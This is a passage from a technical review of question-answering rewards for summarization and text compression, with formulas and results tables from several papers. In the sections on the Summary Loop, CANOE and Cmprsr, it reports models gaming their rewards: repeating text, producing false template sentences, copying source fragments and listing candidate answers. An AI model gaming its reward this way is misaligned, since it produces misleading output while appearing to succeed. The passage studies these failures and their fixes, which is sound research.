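*Towards Question-Answering as an Automatic Metric for Evaluating the Content Quality* (Deutsch, Bedrax-Weiss and Roth, 2020) reports a larger test, with a less favorable result for single summaries. The test used expert ratings of summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles by 16 systems. Comparing the systems' average scores gave a correlation with the ratings of 0.68 for APES and 0.61 for ROUGE-1. Comparing different summaries of the same article gave only 0.10 for APES and 0.28 for ROUGE-1. Deutsch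 and colleagues suggest that the question-answering model makes many mistakes, which average out over thousands of questions but not over the few that apply to one summary.

A reward scores one summary at a time, so the lower figure is more relevant. Reinforcement learning averages over many updates, which should cancel some random mistakes, but it will reinforce any mistake the answerer makes consistently.

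The same study measured two of the weaknesses in the Leeds example. Questions about names covered only 57% of the facts that Pyramid annotators had marked in a sample of reference summaries, while questions about all noun phrases covered 91%. Exact matching was also too strict. When the answerer correctly recognized that a CNN/Daily Mail summary contained an answer, its response was marked correct 33.2% of the time by exact matching and 86.3% of the time by a human judge.

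### A reward with four parts

Eyal and colleagues trained a summarizer to score well on APES without reinforcement learning, by adding a term to the ordinary loss that taught the model to recognize the important names in the article. *Reinforced Extractive Summarization with Question-Focused Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2018) used the answerer's success as a reward, and *Guiding Extractive Summarization with Question-Answering Rewards* (Arumae and Liu, 2019) expanded the method.

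Their summarizer is extractive. It goes through the article and gives each word $t$ a label $y_t$, which is 1 if the word belongs in the summary and 0 if not. In the 2019 version, it can also select or skip whole phrases of up to five words. The total reward for a set of labels $y$ is

$$R(y)=R_c(y)+\gamma R_a(y)+\alpha R_f(y)+\beta R_l(y),$$

where the weights $\gamma$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from tuning on held-out articles. The four parts are

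$$R_c=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P(e_k^*\mid y,Q_k),\qquad R_a=\frac{U(y,y^*)}{|y^*|},$$

$$R_f=-\sum_{t=2}^{|y|}|y_t-y_{t-1}|,\qquad R_l=-\left|\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}y_t-\delta\right|.$$

The answering part, $R_c$, is the log probability that the answerer gives to the correct answer $e_k^*$, averaged over up to ten questions $Q_k$. As in the reward used by Roit and colleagues, the logarithm gives the most influence to the questions whose correct answers receive the lowest probabilities.

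$R_a$ is the share of the reference summary's words that the generated summary contains. It is essentially ROUGE-1 recall, so word overlap is still part of the reward. (The 2018 version counted word pairs instead.)

$R_f$ approximates fluency by subtracting one point each time the labels switch between selected and skipped. A 60-word summary taken as one block from the middle of the article loses two points, while 60 words taken in 20 separate pieces lose 40. This discourages fragments, but it doesn't measure whether the pieces make sense together.

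$R_l$ keeps the share of selected words close to a target $\delta$. The 2019 version uses the first 400 words of the article and a target of 0.15, or about 60 words.

The answerer chooses its answer from a fixed list of words that occur as answers at least five times in the dataset, rather than copying it from the summary. For CNN, the list has 6,167 entries when the blanks are names and 3,678 when they are main verbs. Using a list helps with paraphrase, since the answerer can choose "closed" after reading "shut". But the list may omit someone who is in the news only briefly, and then the reward contains no question with that person's name as the answer.

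### Answering without the summary

In 2018, Arumae and Liu wrote that general knowledge would not be enough to answer their questions. One of their examples was "The first vials of an Ebola vaccine should ___ in Liberia Friday". A reader could probably guess the answer, "land", or something close to it, without seeing a summary.

Their 2019 paper tests how much the answerer needs the summary. They gave the answerer no text, a summary from a model trained without questions, a near-ideal summary (the article's words that also appear in the reference), or the article. These are the percentages of correct answers on held-out articles.

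| Missing word | No text | Baseline summary | Near-ideal summary | Article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main verb | 34.9 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 35.7 |
| Subject or object | 24.4 | 31.2 | 48.6 | 43.3 |
| Name | 15.8 | 32.7 | 54.0 | 46.3 |

The answerer gets 34.9% of main-verb questions right without any text, more than three quarters of its score with a near-ideal summary. The baseline summary adds only 1.4 percentage points, and the article adds even less. Names are much harder to guess from the question alone. Without text, the answerer gets less than a third of its best score on them, and a near-ideal summary adds 38 percentage points.

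Points earned without the summary don't favor one summary over another, because every summary of the article gets them. They do add noise, since this method multiplies each update by the whole reward without first subtracting a baseline such as the greedy summary's score. The bigger problem is that they leave little room for a better summary to raise the reward. Replacing the baseline summary with a near-ideal one raises accuracy by 21.3 points for names but by only 8.6 for main verbs.

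The reward may have depended on the summary even less during training. Reinforcement learning uses the training articles, and the answerer seems to have memorized many of the answers for those articles. It got 68.1% of main verbs and 61.0% of names right with no text, compared with 76.9% and 85.2% when given a near-ideal summary.

One remedy is to remove questions that the answerer can guess. *CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) does this for image captions. It rewards a caption according to how accurately a text-only language model answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. It uses only questions that a second model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly without it. It also shuffles the options each time, in case the language model prefers a particular position. Jeong and colleagues instead subtract the score that the answerer gets without a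 summary.

### Did the questions improve the summaries?

On CNN, the baseline model trained without questions had a ROUGE-1 score of 16.4. After reinforcement learning with the four-part reward, the score was 27.4 with questions about names, 26.7 with questions about main verbs, and 26.2 with questions about subjects and objects. Copying the article's first three sentences gave 28.8.

The gain of up to 11 points is weak evidence that the questions help, because the reward also counts shared words directly, and Arumae and Liu did not test the other three parts without the questions. The results for main verbs suggest that those parts produced much of the gain. The answers to main-verb questions hardly depend on the summary, yet this version did almost as well as the one with names, and on Daily Mail it did better (26.9 against 25.7).

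Adding questions didn't help in the 2018 experiments either. Increasing the number from one to five per article lowered ROUGE-2 slightly, from 11.2 to 10.8, whether the questions were about names or main verbs. Arumae and Liu suggest that the texts were too short for more questions to make a difference, since that model read only the first 100 words of each article. The answerer also got only 12.8% to 15.7% of held-out questions about names right.

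The 2019 paper has better evidence, which comes from people answering questions. Crowdworkers saw an article with one kind of summary and filled in three blanks in text from the reference summary. The two extractive models' summaries appeared as bold words in the article.

| Summary | Correct answers | Informativeness (1 to 5) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 87.3% | 4.23 | 69.5 |
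| Four-part reward, questions about names | 62.3% | 2.14 | 95.0 |
| Trained without questions | 53.7% | 1.76 | 87.9 |
| Abstractive baseline | 52.3% | 2.14 | 100.9 |

People answered the questions in this test, so a summarizer that had only learned to exploit the automatic answerer would have gained nothing. But the questions were the same kind as in the reward, and readers rated the summaries no more informative than those of the abstractive baseline. The test was also small, with 80 articles divided among four kinds of summary, which left about 20 articles and 60 questions for each. A difference of nine or ten points could partly reflect which articles each model was given. Even if the improvement is real, it could come from the word-overlap part of the reward.

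### Multiple-choice questions about who did what

A question with one missing name doesn't always test whether the summary relates the names correctly. An answerer that only looks for a likely noun will fill in "Police arrested the ___" the same way whether the summary says that police arrested the mayor or that the mayor arrested police. Huang, Wu and Wang (2020) designed questions about the relation itself in *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Abstractive Summarization with Semantic-Driven Cloze Reward*.

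They start with a program that extracts triples from the reference, each consisting of a subject, a predicate and an object. "Federal Reserve increases interest rates" gives the triple (Federal Reserve, increases, interest rates). Removing both the subject and the object produces the question "___ increases ___", with these options:

- Federal Reserve, interest rates (correct)
- interest rates, Federal Reserve (subject and object swapped)
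- American economy, interest rates (different subject)
- Federal Reserve, potential risks (different object)

The replacement words come from other triples in the article's most important sentences. A second kind of question removes the predicate, and its wrong options are predicates from the same sentences, such as "signals" or "discussed". When there are more than three possible wrong options, a language model picks the ones that make the most fluent sentences. Multiple choice also avoids penalizing paraphrases, because the answerer doesn't have to produce the reference's exact words.

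The answerer was right on 97% of held-out questions for the New York Times dataset and 95% for CNN/Daily Mail when it read important sentences from the article. Huang and colleagues do not report its accuracy without the text. That may also be high, because general knowledge is enough to reject the claim that interest rates increase the Federal Reserve. An answerer could also find the correct option in this example without reading the question, by comparing all four options. Only the correct one has a subject that is also the subject of another option and an object that is also the object of another.

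The cloze reward $R_{cloze}$ is the average probability that the answerer gives to the correct options. The total reward adds it to a weighted average of ROUGE scores:

$$R(y)=R_{rouge}(y)+0.05\,R_{cloze}(y).$$

Raising the average probability from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.01 to the reward when ROUGE is on a scale from 0 to 1, which equals one ROUGE point on the usual scale of 100. Raising it from 0 to 1 adds only five points. Training uses the self-critical method, so any part of the cloze score that doesn't depend on the summary cancels out.

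The small extra reward noticeably affected ROUGE. The summarizer in this comparison has an additional network that reads a graph of the people, things and relations in the article. The graph can cover the whole article or treat each paragraph separately, and the table shows the better version for each dataset.

| Training | ROUGE-1, NYT | ROUGE-2, NYT | ROUGE-1, CNN/Daily Mail | ROUGE-2, CNN/Daily Mail |
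|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 49.54 | 33.84 | 40.38 | 18.40 |
| ROUGE reward | 50.47 | 33.95 | 43.10 | 17.58 |
| ROUGE and cloze rewards | 51.29 | 34.97 | 43.93 | 20.37 |

Adding the cloze reward gave higher ROUGE scores than training on ROUGE alone. Li and colleagues found the same for the entailment reward on headlines. On CNN/Daily Mail, training on ROUGE alone had lowered ROUGE-2, and adding the cloze reward raised it above its original level. ROUGE doesn't use the answerer, so the answerer's mistakes don't explain the gains. But the questions come from the same references that ROUGE uses, so the gains show only that the summaries moved closer to those references.

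### Fewer substitutions, more hallucinations

Huang and colleagues also asked three people to check summaries of 100 New York Times articles for three kinds of error. A hallucination is content that isn't in the article. An out-of-context error is a fact from the article that is misleading because its context is missing or wrong. A deletion or substitution error is a missing or wrong subject, object or clause. Each percentage is the share of summaries in which at least two of the three people found that kind of error.

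| Summaries | Informativeness (1 to 5) | Hallucination | Out of context | Deletion or substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE reward, no graph | 3.94 | 9% | 26% | 22% |
| ROUGE and cloze rewards, with graph | 4.12 | 23% | 14% | 9% |
| BART | 4.44 | 16% | 15% | 12% |
| Human-written | 4.47 | 21% | 10% | 10% |

Deletion and substitution errors, which the wrong options in the cloze questions imitate, fell by more than half. Out-of-context errors fell by almost half, but hallucinations rose from 9% to 23%.

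The comparison can't show which change caused these differences, because the model with the cloze reward also had the graph network, and there are no human ratings for a model with the graph and the ROUGE reward alone. The graph represents who did what to whom, so it could have reduced substitutions without the cloze questions. It also accounts for more of the ROUGE-1 gain. Among the models trained on ROUGE, adding the graph raised the New York Times score from 49.17 to 50.47, and then adding the cloze reward raised it to 51.29.

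Some of the hallucinations may be harmless. Human writers produced almost as many, often by adding background knowledge, such as writing "Massachusetts" when the article mentioned only Boston. The people checking the summaries did not distinguish such additions from invented facts.

The reward doesn't discourage either kind and, like Entail, can even give credit for repeating an unsupported detail from the reference. Huang and colleagues found that summaries with out-of-context or substitution errors had lower cloze scores overall, but that summaries with hallucinations scored slightly higher than those without. ROUGE scores followed the same pattern. These higher scores can't fully explain the increase in hallucinations, since the model trained only on ROUGE had the fewest.

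### Asking questions of both summaries

Questions generated from the reference can show what a summary omits, but not the facts it invents that the reference never mentions. In *Using Question Answering Rewards to Improve Abstractive Summarization*, Gunasekara, Feigenblat and colleagues (2021) therefore also generated questions from the summarizer's output and answered them from the reference. Their program writes one ordinary question per sentence, rather than a fill-in-the-blank question, and discards any with an answer longer than five words.

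Let $Q$ be the questions from both summaries, $a_G(q)$ the answer to question $q$ according to the generated summary, and $a_H(q)$ the answer according to the human-written one. The reward is the average similarity of the answers:

$$R=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\text{sim}\bigl(a_G(q),a_H(q)\bigr).$$

The similarity is based on how many characters must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other. It is 1 for identical answers and decreases as the number of edits grows. The paper gives an example from SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations with human-written summaries. Tags such as "person_0" replace the names in the example. Two people plan to visit the grandmother of one of them, and the other will buy chocolate. The generated summary leaves out one of the visitors and adds a cake.

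| Question | Source of question | Human-written summary | Generated summary | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who will visit? | Human-written | person_1 and person_0 | person_1 | 0.38 |
| Who will buy chocolate? | Human-written | person_0 | person_0 | 1.00 |
| When is the visit? | Generated | tonight | tonight | 1.00 |
| What will person_0 buy? | Generated | chocolate | chocolate and cake | 0.50 |

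The average is 0.72, and both errors lower it. But counting characters is a poor way to compare these answers. "person_0" and "person_1" differ by one character, so naming the wrong person would still score about 0.88, far more than leaving out one of two visitors. Mixing up speakers is a common error in conversation summaries, and this reward barely penalizes it. Gunasekara and colleagues also tried a similarity measure based on meaning, but the results were not significantly better.

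The reward contains no ROUGE. Training used PPO (proximal policy optimization) with a KL penalty. PPO is a form of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can change the model. For 30 examples from each dataset, six language-processing researchers then compared summaries from before and after this training. Three of them judged each pair, and they could call a pair equal. The table shows how many times they preferred each version.

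| Model and dataset | ROUGE-1 before | ROUGE-1 after | More factual: before / after | Higher quality: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, SAMSum | 52.85 | 55.50 | 6 / 16 | 6 / 16 |
| PEGASUS, SAMSum | 52.86 | 55.43 | 7 / 16 | 4 / 13 |
| BART, XSum | 45.58 | 46.98 | 1 / 15 | 4 / 18 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 47.33 | 48.11 | 5 / 14 | 5 / 14 |

The new summaries won every comparison, even though the reward used an average of only 2.5 questions per summary on SAMSum and 1.4 on XSum. The question-answering reward therefore improved on imitation, but Gunasekara and colleagues did not train a model with a ROUGE reward, so we can't tell whether theirs works better.

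The XSum ratings of factual consistency require particular caution because the raters saw the reference summary placed in front of the article. This restored the article's opening sentence, but it also let the raters accept details that the summarizer had never seen. Most XSum references contain such details, so the reward can encourage the model to guess them, and these raters would have counted a correct guess as factual. The SAMSum ratings are better evidence of faithfulness because the summary writers worked from the same conversation that the model saw.

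## Question-answering rewards built from the source document

A question-answering reward can also take its questions from the article being summarized. Training then needs no human-written summaries, and a detail that appears only in the reference no longer earns credit. The drawback is that no human has picked out the important facts, as the writer of a reference summary does. An article about the storm in Leeds might also name a head teacher, a bus company and last year's storm, and a program that turns every name into a question treats them all as equally important.

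### Answer overlap and answer confidence

Scialom and colleagues ask about every name. Their program removes each named entity from the article in turn, and a BERT model trained on SQuAD tries to recover it from the summary. Let $q_i$ be one of the $N$ questions, $a_i$ the correct answer, and $\hat a_i$ the answer that the model finds in summary $S$. The two scores are

$$QA_{F1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}F_1(\hat a_i,a_i),\qquad QA_{conf}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(a_i\mid q_i,S).$$

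Answer overlap, $QA_{F1}$, measures how many words the chosen answer shares with the correct one. Answer confidence, $QA_{conf}$, is the probability the question-answering model gives the correct answer, whether or not it chooses that answer. If the right name gets a probability of 0.4 and a wrong one gets 0.5, overlap is zero but confidence is 0.4. Confidence can therefore reflect an improvement too small to change the chosen answer.

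Scialom and colleagues compared both scores with the human ratings from the three-model experiment by Paulus and colleagues. They also computed versions of the scores using questions from the reference summary.

| Score | Source of questions | Correlation with readability | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | – | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Answer overlap | Reference | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Answer confidence | Reference | 0.19 | 0.23 |
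| Answer overlap | Article | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Answer confidence | Article | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The answerer's confidence on questions from the article correlated best with both ratings, although a correlation of 0.33 is still weak. It even correlated better with readability than a score based on BERT's language modeling (0.21). One possible reason is that a third of the summaries came from the model trained on ROUGE alone, and its trailing fragments may have lowered the answerer's confidence.

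### Fitting the reward to human ratings

To combine the scores, Scialom and colleagues used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that discourages large weights. The target was the geometric mean of readability and relevance, which is high only when both ratings are high. They fitted different sets of scores to a random half of the data, tested them on the other half, and repeated this 1,000 times. The best set gave the reward

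$$r=0.8576\,\text{ROUGE-L}+2.274\,QA_{conf}+0.6413\,QA_{F1}.$$

The reward still includes ROUGE-L, so the method needs reference summaries for at least part of its training data. ROUGE-L makes up about 23% of the total in the fitted weights. For comparison, Scialom and colleagues also trained a model that weights the three scores equally, which raises ROUGE-L's share to a third.

Three English speakers then rated summaries of 50 CNN/Daily Mail articles from 1 to 10.

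| Training | Readability | Relevance | ROUGE-L | Answer confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.07 | 5.82 | 37.44 | 40.12 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.14 | 5.48 | 41.60 | 37.90 |
| Three scores, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 | 38.33 | 41.01 |
| Three scores, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 | 37.94 | 41.39 |
| Human-written summaries | 7.27 | 7.40 | – | – |

Both question-answering models beat the imitation model on relevance by a statistically significant margin. Readability stayed about the same with fitted weights but fell by more than a point with equal weights. Scialom and colleagues attribute the fall to the larger weight on ROUGE-L.

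The fitted formula does not reflect that fall. It gives 136.4 for both models when applied to their average scores, although the raters put them a full point apart on readability. Its weights were fitted to summaries by three older models, and the new models' summaries could differ in ways those did not.

A difference in the loss also confounds the comparison with the ROUGE model. The question-answering models used a mixed loss with $\gamma=0.5$, which gives imitation half the weight. Scialom and colleagues describe their ROUGE model as following Paulus and colleagues, whose mixed loss gave imitation a weight of only 0.0016. Some of the difference between 2.14 and 6.96 may therefore come from the loss and not the reward. A lower $\gamma$ means more imitation, although Scialom and colleagues take their lower $\gamma$ as a sign that their reward depends less on imitation to keep summaries readable.

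Experiments that added texts without reference summaries give better evidence for the question-based reward. These texts made up half of the training data, and the questions supplied their only reward. To compensate, the weight on ROUGE-L was doubled for the other half. Adding Reddit posts left relevance almost unchanged at 6.26. Adding articles from the CNN/Daily Mail validation set raised relevance to 6.75, though readability fell to 6.40. Adding the test articles gave 6.80 for relevance and 6.89 for readability, but in that case the model had adapted to the same articles the raters used to judge it, though without seeing their reference summaries.

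### Filling in the blanks of the article

*The Summary Loop* (Laban, Hsi and colleagues, 2020) removes reference summaries from the reward. The method tests 15 keywords rather than every name, choosing them by tf-idf, a score that is high for words frequent in one document and rare in others. It blanks out every occurrence of these keywords in the article. A BERT model, called the coverage model, then reads the summary together with the blanked article and fills in the blanks.

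The coverage model can guess many blanks from the surrounding text. If "Chile" is visible, "Santiago" is a good guess for a blank near the word "capital". Laban and colleagues therefore subtract the share of blanks that the model fills correctly when the summary is empty:

$$\text{Coverage}(D,S)=\text{Raw}(D,S)-\text{Raw}(D,\varnothing),$$

where $D$ is the article, $S$ the summary and $\varnothing$ an empty summary.

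| Text given as the summary | Average words | Blanks filled correctly | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 33.4% | 0 |
| Human-written headline | 9.6 | 47.8% | 14.4% |
| First 10 words of the article | 10 | 42.8% | 9.4% |
| CNN/Daily Mail reference | 45.8 | 72.6% | 39.2% |
| First 46 words of the article | 46 | 64.9% | 31.5% |

Headlines and reference summaries scored higher than article openings of the same length, so the score partly rewards choosing and rewording content. This is encouraging because the coverage model was trained with the first 50 words of each article in place of a summary, which should have favored openings. In a third dataset, however, openings scored slightly higher than the human-written summaries.

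The subtraction makes scores comparable across articles, but it has no effect on training here, because self-critical training already cancels any part of the score that doesn't depend on the summary.

A model could fill the blanks well with a bare list of keywords, and the usual mixed loss would need references to prevent this. The reward instead includes a fluency score from a language model trained on news:

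$$R=5\,\text{Coverage}+\text{Fluency}.$$

Fluency is the summary's log probability, rescaled to fall mostly between 0 and 1. It does not guarantee good grammar. In one published example, a model with a 24-word limit wrote a summary that began "Pinera said Chileans have been canceled the hosting of the APEC summit". The summary's coverage score was 0.33, compared with 0.22 for a grammatical seven-word sentence from a model with a ten-word limit.

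### Exploits and penalties in the Summary Loop

During training, the summarizer learned three ways to raise its reward with bad summaries. Laban and colleagues wrote a rule to detect each one and subtracted 2 points whenever a rule applied. The final model's average coverage and fluency on CNN/Daily Mail contribute about 2.6 points to the reward, so a penalty removes most of it.

| Exploit | Rule that triggers the penalty | Final summaries affected |
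|---|---|---|
| Repeating text | Any three-word sequence occurs twice | 2% |
| Stopping mid-sentence at the length limit | The summary has no end marker | 5% |
| Filling in a template | One word occupies the same position in over half of the last 100 summaries | 2.5% |

The model filled the template "X talks with Y about the Z" with names and keywords from each article. This reliably produced a small coverage score, but the statement about who had talked to whom was often false. A coverage model that checks only whether the right words appear is unlikely to penalize such a statement.

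The rules work against the patterns they describe, but they don't change what the coverage score measures. A template with names of varying length could avoid triggering the position rule, because "talks" would be the second word in some summaries and the third or fourth in others. Laban and colleagues also froze the coverage and fluency models during training, so that the two models could not adapt to the summarizer in ways that raised the reward without improving the summaries.

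The model scored 37.7 ROUGE-1 on CNN/Daily Mail without having seen any reference summaries. GPT-2, the language model it started from, scored 29.3 when prompted to summarize, and two supervised systems scored 39.5 and 41.2. Since ROUGE was not in the reward, the gain over GPT-2 is good evidence that the model learned to select relevant content. Its summaries had slightly higher coverage than the human-written ones (0.404 against 0.392) with fewer words, but this more likely reflects direct training on the coverage score than better summaries.

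One of the authors checked 200 summaries from each system for errors without knowing which system had written them.

| System | ROUGE-1 | Inaccurate | Ungrammatical | Average length of copied passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator (supervised) | 39.5 | 11% | 7% | 25.2 words |
| Bottom-Up (supervised) | 41.2 | 31% | 15% | 14.8 words |
| Summary Loop | 37.7 | 24% | 18% | 7.8 words |

The Summary Loop model made more than twice as many factual errors as the pointer-generator, which had fewer chances to make mistakes because it copied long passages. The Summary Loop model rephrased more than Bottom-Up but was inaccurate less often. Keyword coverage would miss some of its errors, such as a summary that said couples were opting for religious ceremonies when the article reported that religious weddings had fallen out of favor in Britain. Laban and colleagues suggest adding a fact-checking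 model to the reward.

### Checking the summary's own claims

Questions written from the article test whether a summary includes the article's content, but testing whether the article supports the summary requires questions written from the summary. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) introduces QAGS, a metric that uses such questions. A program picks names and noun phrases from the summary, and a trained model writes questions that have them as answers. After filtering, QAGS keeps 20 questions. A question-answering model answers each question twice, once from the article and once from the summary, and the score is the average word overlap between the two answers.

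In one example, the article says that Usman Khan stabbed people in London and that a bystander sprayed him with a fire extinguisher. The summary gets the name, the place and the weapons wrong. The last column gives the overlap as a standard F1 score, which ignores "a" and "the".

| Question | Answer from the article | Answer from the summary | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attacker have? | a large knife | a knife and a fire extinguisher | 0.33 |
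| When did the attack take place? | Friday | Friday afternoon | 0.67 |
| What is the attacker's name? | Usman Khan | Faisal Khan | 0.50 |
| Where did the attack take place? | Fishmongers' Hall | Cambridge University building | 0.00 |

The low average reflects the errors, but a wrong first name still gets half credit. The opposite mistake occurs in another example, where the answers "six separate catacombs" and "ancient Egypt" were both correct but scored zero because they had no words in common.

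On CNN/Daily Mail summaries, QAGS had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of factual consistency, compared with 0.24 for ROUGE-L. On XSum, its correlation was only 0.17, compared with 0.09 for ROUGE-L. On the sentence pairs that Falke and colleagues had collected, QAGS ranked the correct sentence higher 72.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% for their BERT entailment classifier and 83.9% for people.

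The number of questions mattered more than the quality of the answerer. The correlation for CNN/Daily Mail was 0.42 with five questions and 0.58 with 50, while a stronger answerer gave a slightly lower correlation than a weaker one. In a sample of 400 questions about XSum summaries, the answerer answered incorrectly 32.5% of the time when using the article and 1.75% when using the summary.

A weakness of QAGS as a reward is that a full copy of the article gets a perfect score. Summaries made of copied sentences should score almost as high, according to Wang and colleagues, and QAGS does not measure whether those sentences are important. Wang and colleagues recommend using it with other metrics because it also does not measure fluency or how much of the article a summary covers.

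### Training on question-answer pairs

QAGS was also too slow for training. In *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, Nan, Nogueira dos Santos and colleagues (2021) estimated that QAGS would take 584 days on one GPU to score six sampled summaries for every CNN/Daily Mail training article. Their replacement, QUALS, is about 55 times faster because a single model writes both the questions and the answers.

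Given a summary $y$, this model generates question-answer pairs $(q_i,a_i)$. QUALS then compares how probable each pair is given the article $x$ and given the summary:

$$\text{QUALS}(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl[\ell(q_i,a_i\mid x)-\ell(q_i,a_i\mid y)\bigr],$$

where $M$ is the number of pairs and $\ell$ is the average log probability per token. A pair based on an invented fact is probable given the summary but improbable given the article, so it lowers the score. One generated summary referred to "AirAsia flight 4U 9525", but the article gave no flight number, and 4U 9525 was a Germanwings flight that appeared in several training examples. The pair asking for the flight scored −2.615, while the pair asking for the airline, which was correct, scored −0.054.

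Ordinary reinforcement learning on QUALS failed. After a few hundred updates, the summaries became unintelligible, and the question writer could no longer produce meaningful question-answer pairs from them. Nan and colleagues instead used contrastive learning, which raises the probability of good summaries and lowers the probability of bad ones. The good examples were reference summaries with high QUALS scores, so the training needed references even though QUALS itself does not. For the bad examples, they sampled six summaries per article, took the lowest-scoring one from each article, and kept the worst of these. They trained only on articles that had both a good and a bad example, which left 6,492 of the 203,540 training articles for XSum and 48,809 of the 287,112 for CNN/Daily Mail.

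| Measure | XSum before | XSum after | CNN/Daily Mail before | CNN/Daily Mail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | 29.8 | 34.4 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| FactCC | 23.6 | 22.4 | 68.3 | 72.8 |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.2 | 44.7 | 44.2 | 44.4 |
| Preferred as more factual | 9 | 18 | 7 | 18 |
| Preferred as more informative | 9 | 22 | 22 | 42 |

The last two rows show how many of 100 pairs human judges decided in favor of each version, with the rest tied. These preferences are the best evidence of improvement, although most pairs were tied on factuality. QAGS is too similar to QUALS to provide much independent evidence. FactCC, a classifier trained to recognize factual errors, works differently, and its scores match the judges' preferences on CNN/Daily Mail but not on XSum.

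Nan and colleagues consider FactCC unsuitable for XSum because it accepted only 21% of the reference summaries. But a low acceptance rate alone doesn't show that the classifier was wrong, since raters in a later study by Roit and colleagues found only 23.6% of XSum references fully supported.

Other versions of the experiment help separate the effect of the reward from that of the training method. Choosing the good and bad examples by ROUGE lowered QAGS below its starting level on both datasets, so contrastive learning alone does not explain the gain. Training on the good examples alone produced about half of the QAGS improvement, so the other half came from making the model's own errors less likely.

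### Language models as question writers and answerers

Recent metrics use a general language model for the whole process. *LongSumEval* (2026) generates questions from both the article and the summary. Its coverage score is the share of important questions from the article that the summary makes answerable, and its consistency score compares answers from the summary with answers from the article. A false answer can count toward coverage because the formula depends only on whether an answer exists, so the consistency score is needed to detect the error. One option for comparing answers is ROUGE-1 F1, which reintroduces the problem of scoring equivalent answers that use different words.

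*SUMONE*, which trains a model to summarize an AI agent's history, uses missing passages instead of questions. It divides the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides half of them at random. A frozen 9-billion-parameter model then tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the visible blocks. This avoids having to choose which facts are important, but it gives a routine tool output the same weight as a key finding.

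The experiments compare the question-answering reward with a language-model judge that scores the summary directly. All the summarizers started from the same 2-billion-parameter model, and both trained versions used the same data and length penalty.

| Reward for the summarizer | Web research (F1) | Software tasks solved | Memory questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no training) | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
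| Judge scores the summary | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| No summarizer, full history | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

None of these tests uses the reconstruction model, so the gains are good evidence that the summaries became more useful. Training on the direct judge gave worse results than reconstruction on all three tests and lowered the memory score below the untrained model's. However, the judge-trained model did much better on memory questions about facts that had changed during the history, scoring 0.71 compared with 0.43 for reconstruction. This may be because a reward for recovering the past gives outdated facts as much value as current ones.

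The amount of hidden text also matters. When only a quarter was hidden, the reconstruction model could infer more from the visible text and depended less on the summary. The Summary Loop had the same problem, since it could fill a third of the blanks without a summary. Hiding three quarters of the text made reconstruction so difficult that the reward became noisy.

### Replacing the source with the answer

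*Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (Si, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses questions to train models to stay faithful to a supplied text. Its method, CANOE, takes facts from the Wikidata knowledge base and has GPT-4o write a passage and a question for each one, producing 10,000 training examples. The model being trained answers each question first in a full sentence and then in a few words.

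The short answer earns a point if it exactly matches the correct one. To score the long answer, the method replaces the original passage with it and asks the model the question again. The long answer earns a point if the model still gets the right short answer. The response earns a third point for using the right format.

Some passages contain deliberately false facts. If a passage says that Super Mario came from Brazil, training treats Brazil as the correct answer. A model that answers from memory loses the reward. This addresses a weakness of earlier question-answering rewards, where the answerer could often do well without the text.

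When trained only on short answers, the model exploited the reward by copying pieces of the source, even when the task called for a full response. Its average quality score from GPT-4o on three long-form tasks fell from 64.3 before training to 23.5, compared with 79.7 for the complete method. Si and colleagues reported no faithfulness score for this version because the copying had made the metric meaningless.

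Training with all three rewards made XSum summaries more faithful, even though the training data contained no summarization. MiniCheck, which was not part of the reward, classified every statement as supported in 74.4% of summaries from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, up from 64.2%, and in 72.4% of those from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, up from 63.4%. The long-answer reward tests only one fact, so a long answer could add several invented details and still earn the point, as long as the answerer still answered correctly.

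### Text compression and lists of possible answers

Question-answering rewards are now common in text compression, which shortens a document for another language model to read. In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) report the clearest recent example of a model exploiting such a reward. They first rewarded the compressor when a language model could answer questions from the compressed text, and the compressor learned to write out many possible answers instead of compressing the text well.

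In the work of Eyal and colleagues, listing names seemed a poor way to exploit the reward because each name gave the question-answering model another chance to be wrong. A modern language model is probably better at picking the answer that fits the question, so such a list would earn a higher reward.

Zakazov and colleagues changed the task from answering questions to reproducing a summary. A language model first summarizes the original text. The reward then depends on how probable that summary $a$ is when the model sees only the compressed text $x_C$ and the instruction $q$:

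$$R_{qual}=\frac{1}{1-\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i}\log P(a_i\mid q,x_C,a_{<i})}.$$

The reward is 1 if the model assigns every word in the summary a probability of 1, and it falls toward 0 as the summary becomes less likely. A list of short answers would help the model less in predicting a whole summary. A separate reward penalizes text longer than the requested length.

For meeting transcripts compressed to a tenth of their length, accuracy on questions rose from 0.17 to 0.20 after training, even though the untrained model's outputs were longer, at about 17% of the original length. This is a fair test because questions were no longer part of the reward. The gain did not carry over to LongBench, a collection of other long texts, where accuracy went from 0.19 to 0.18 after training, again with shorter outputs.

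*EffComp* (2026) keeps the question-answering reward but only lets the compressor select sentences from the source, so it can't write its own list of answers. If $\tau$ is the share of the text that it keeps, the reward is

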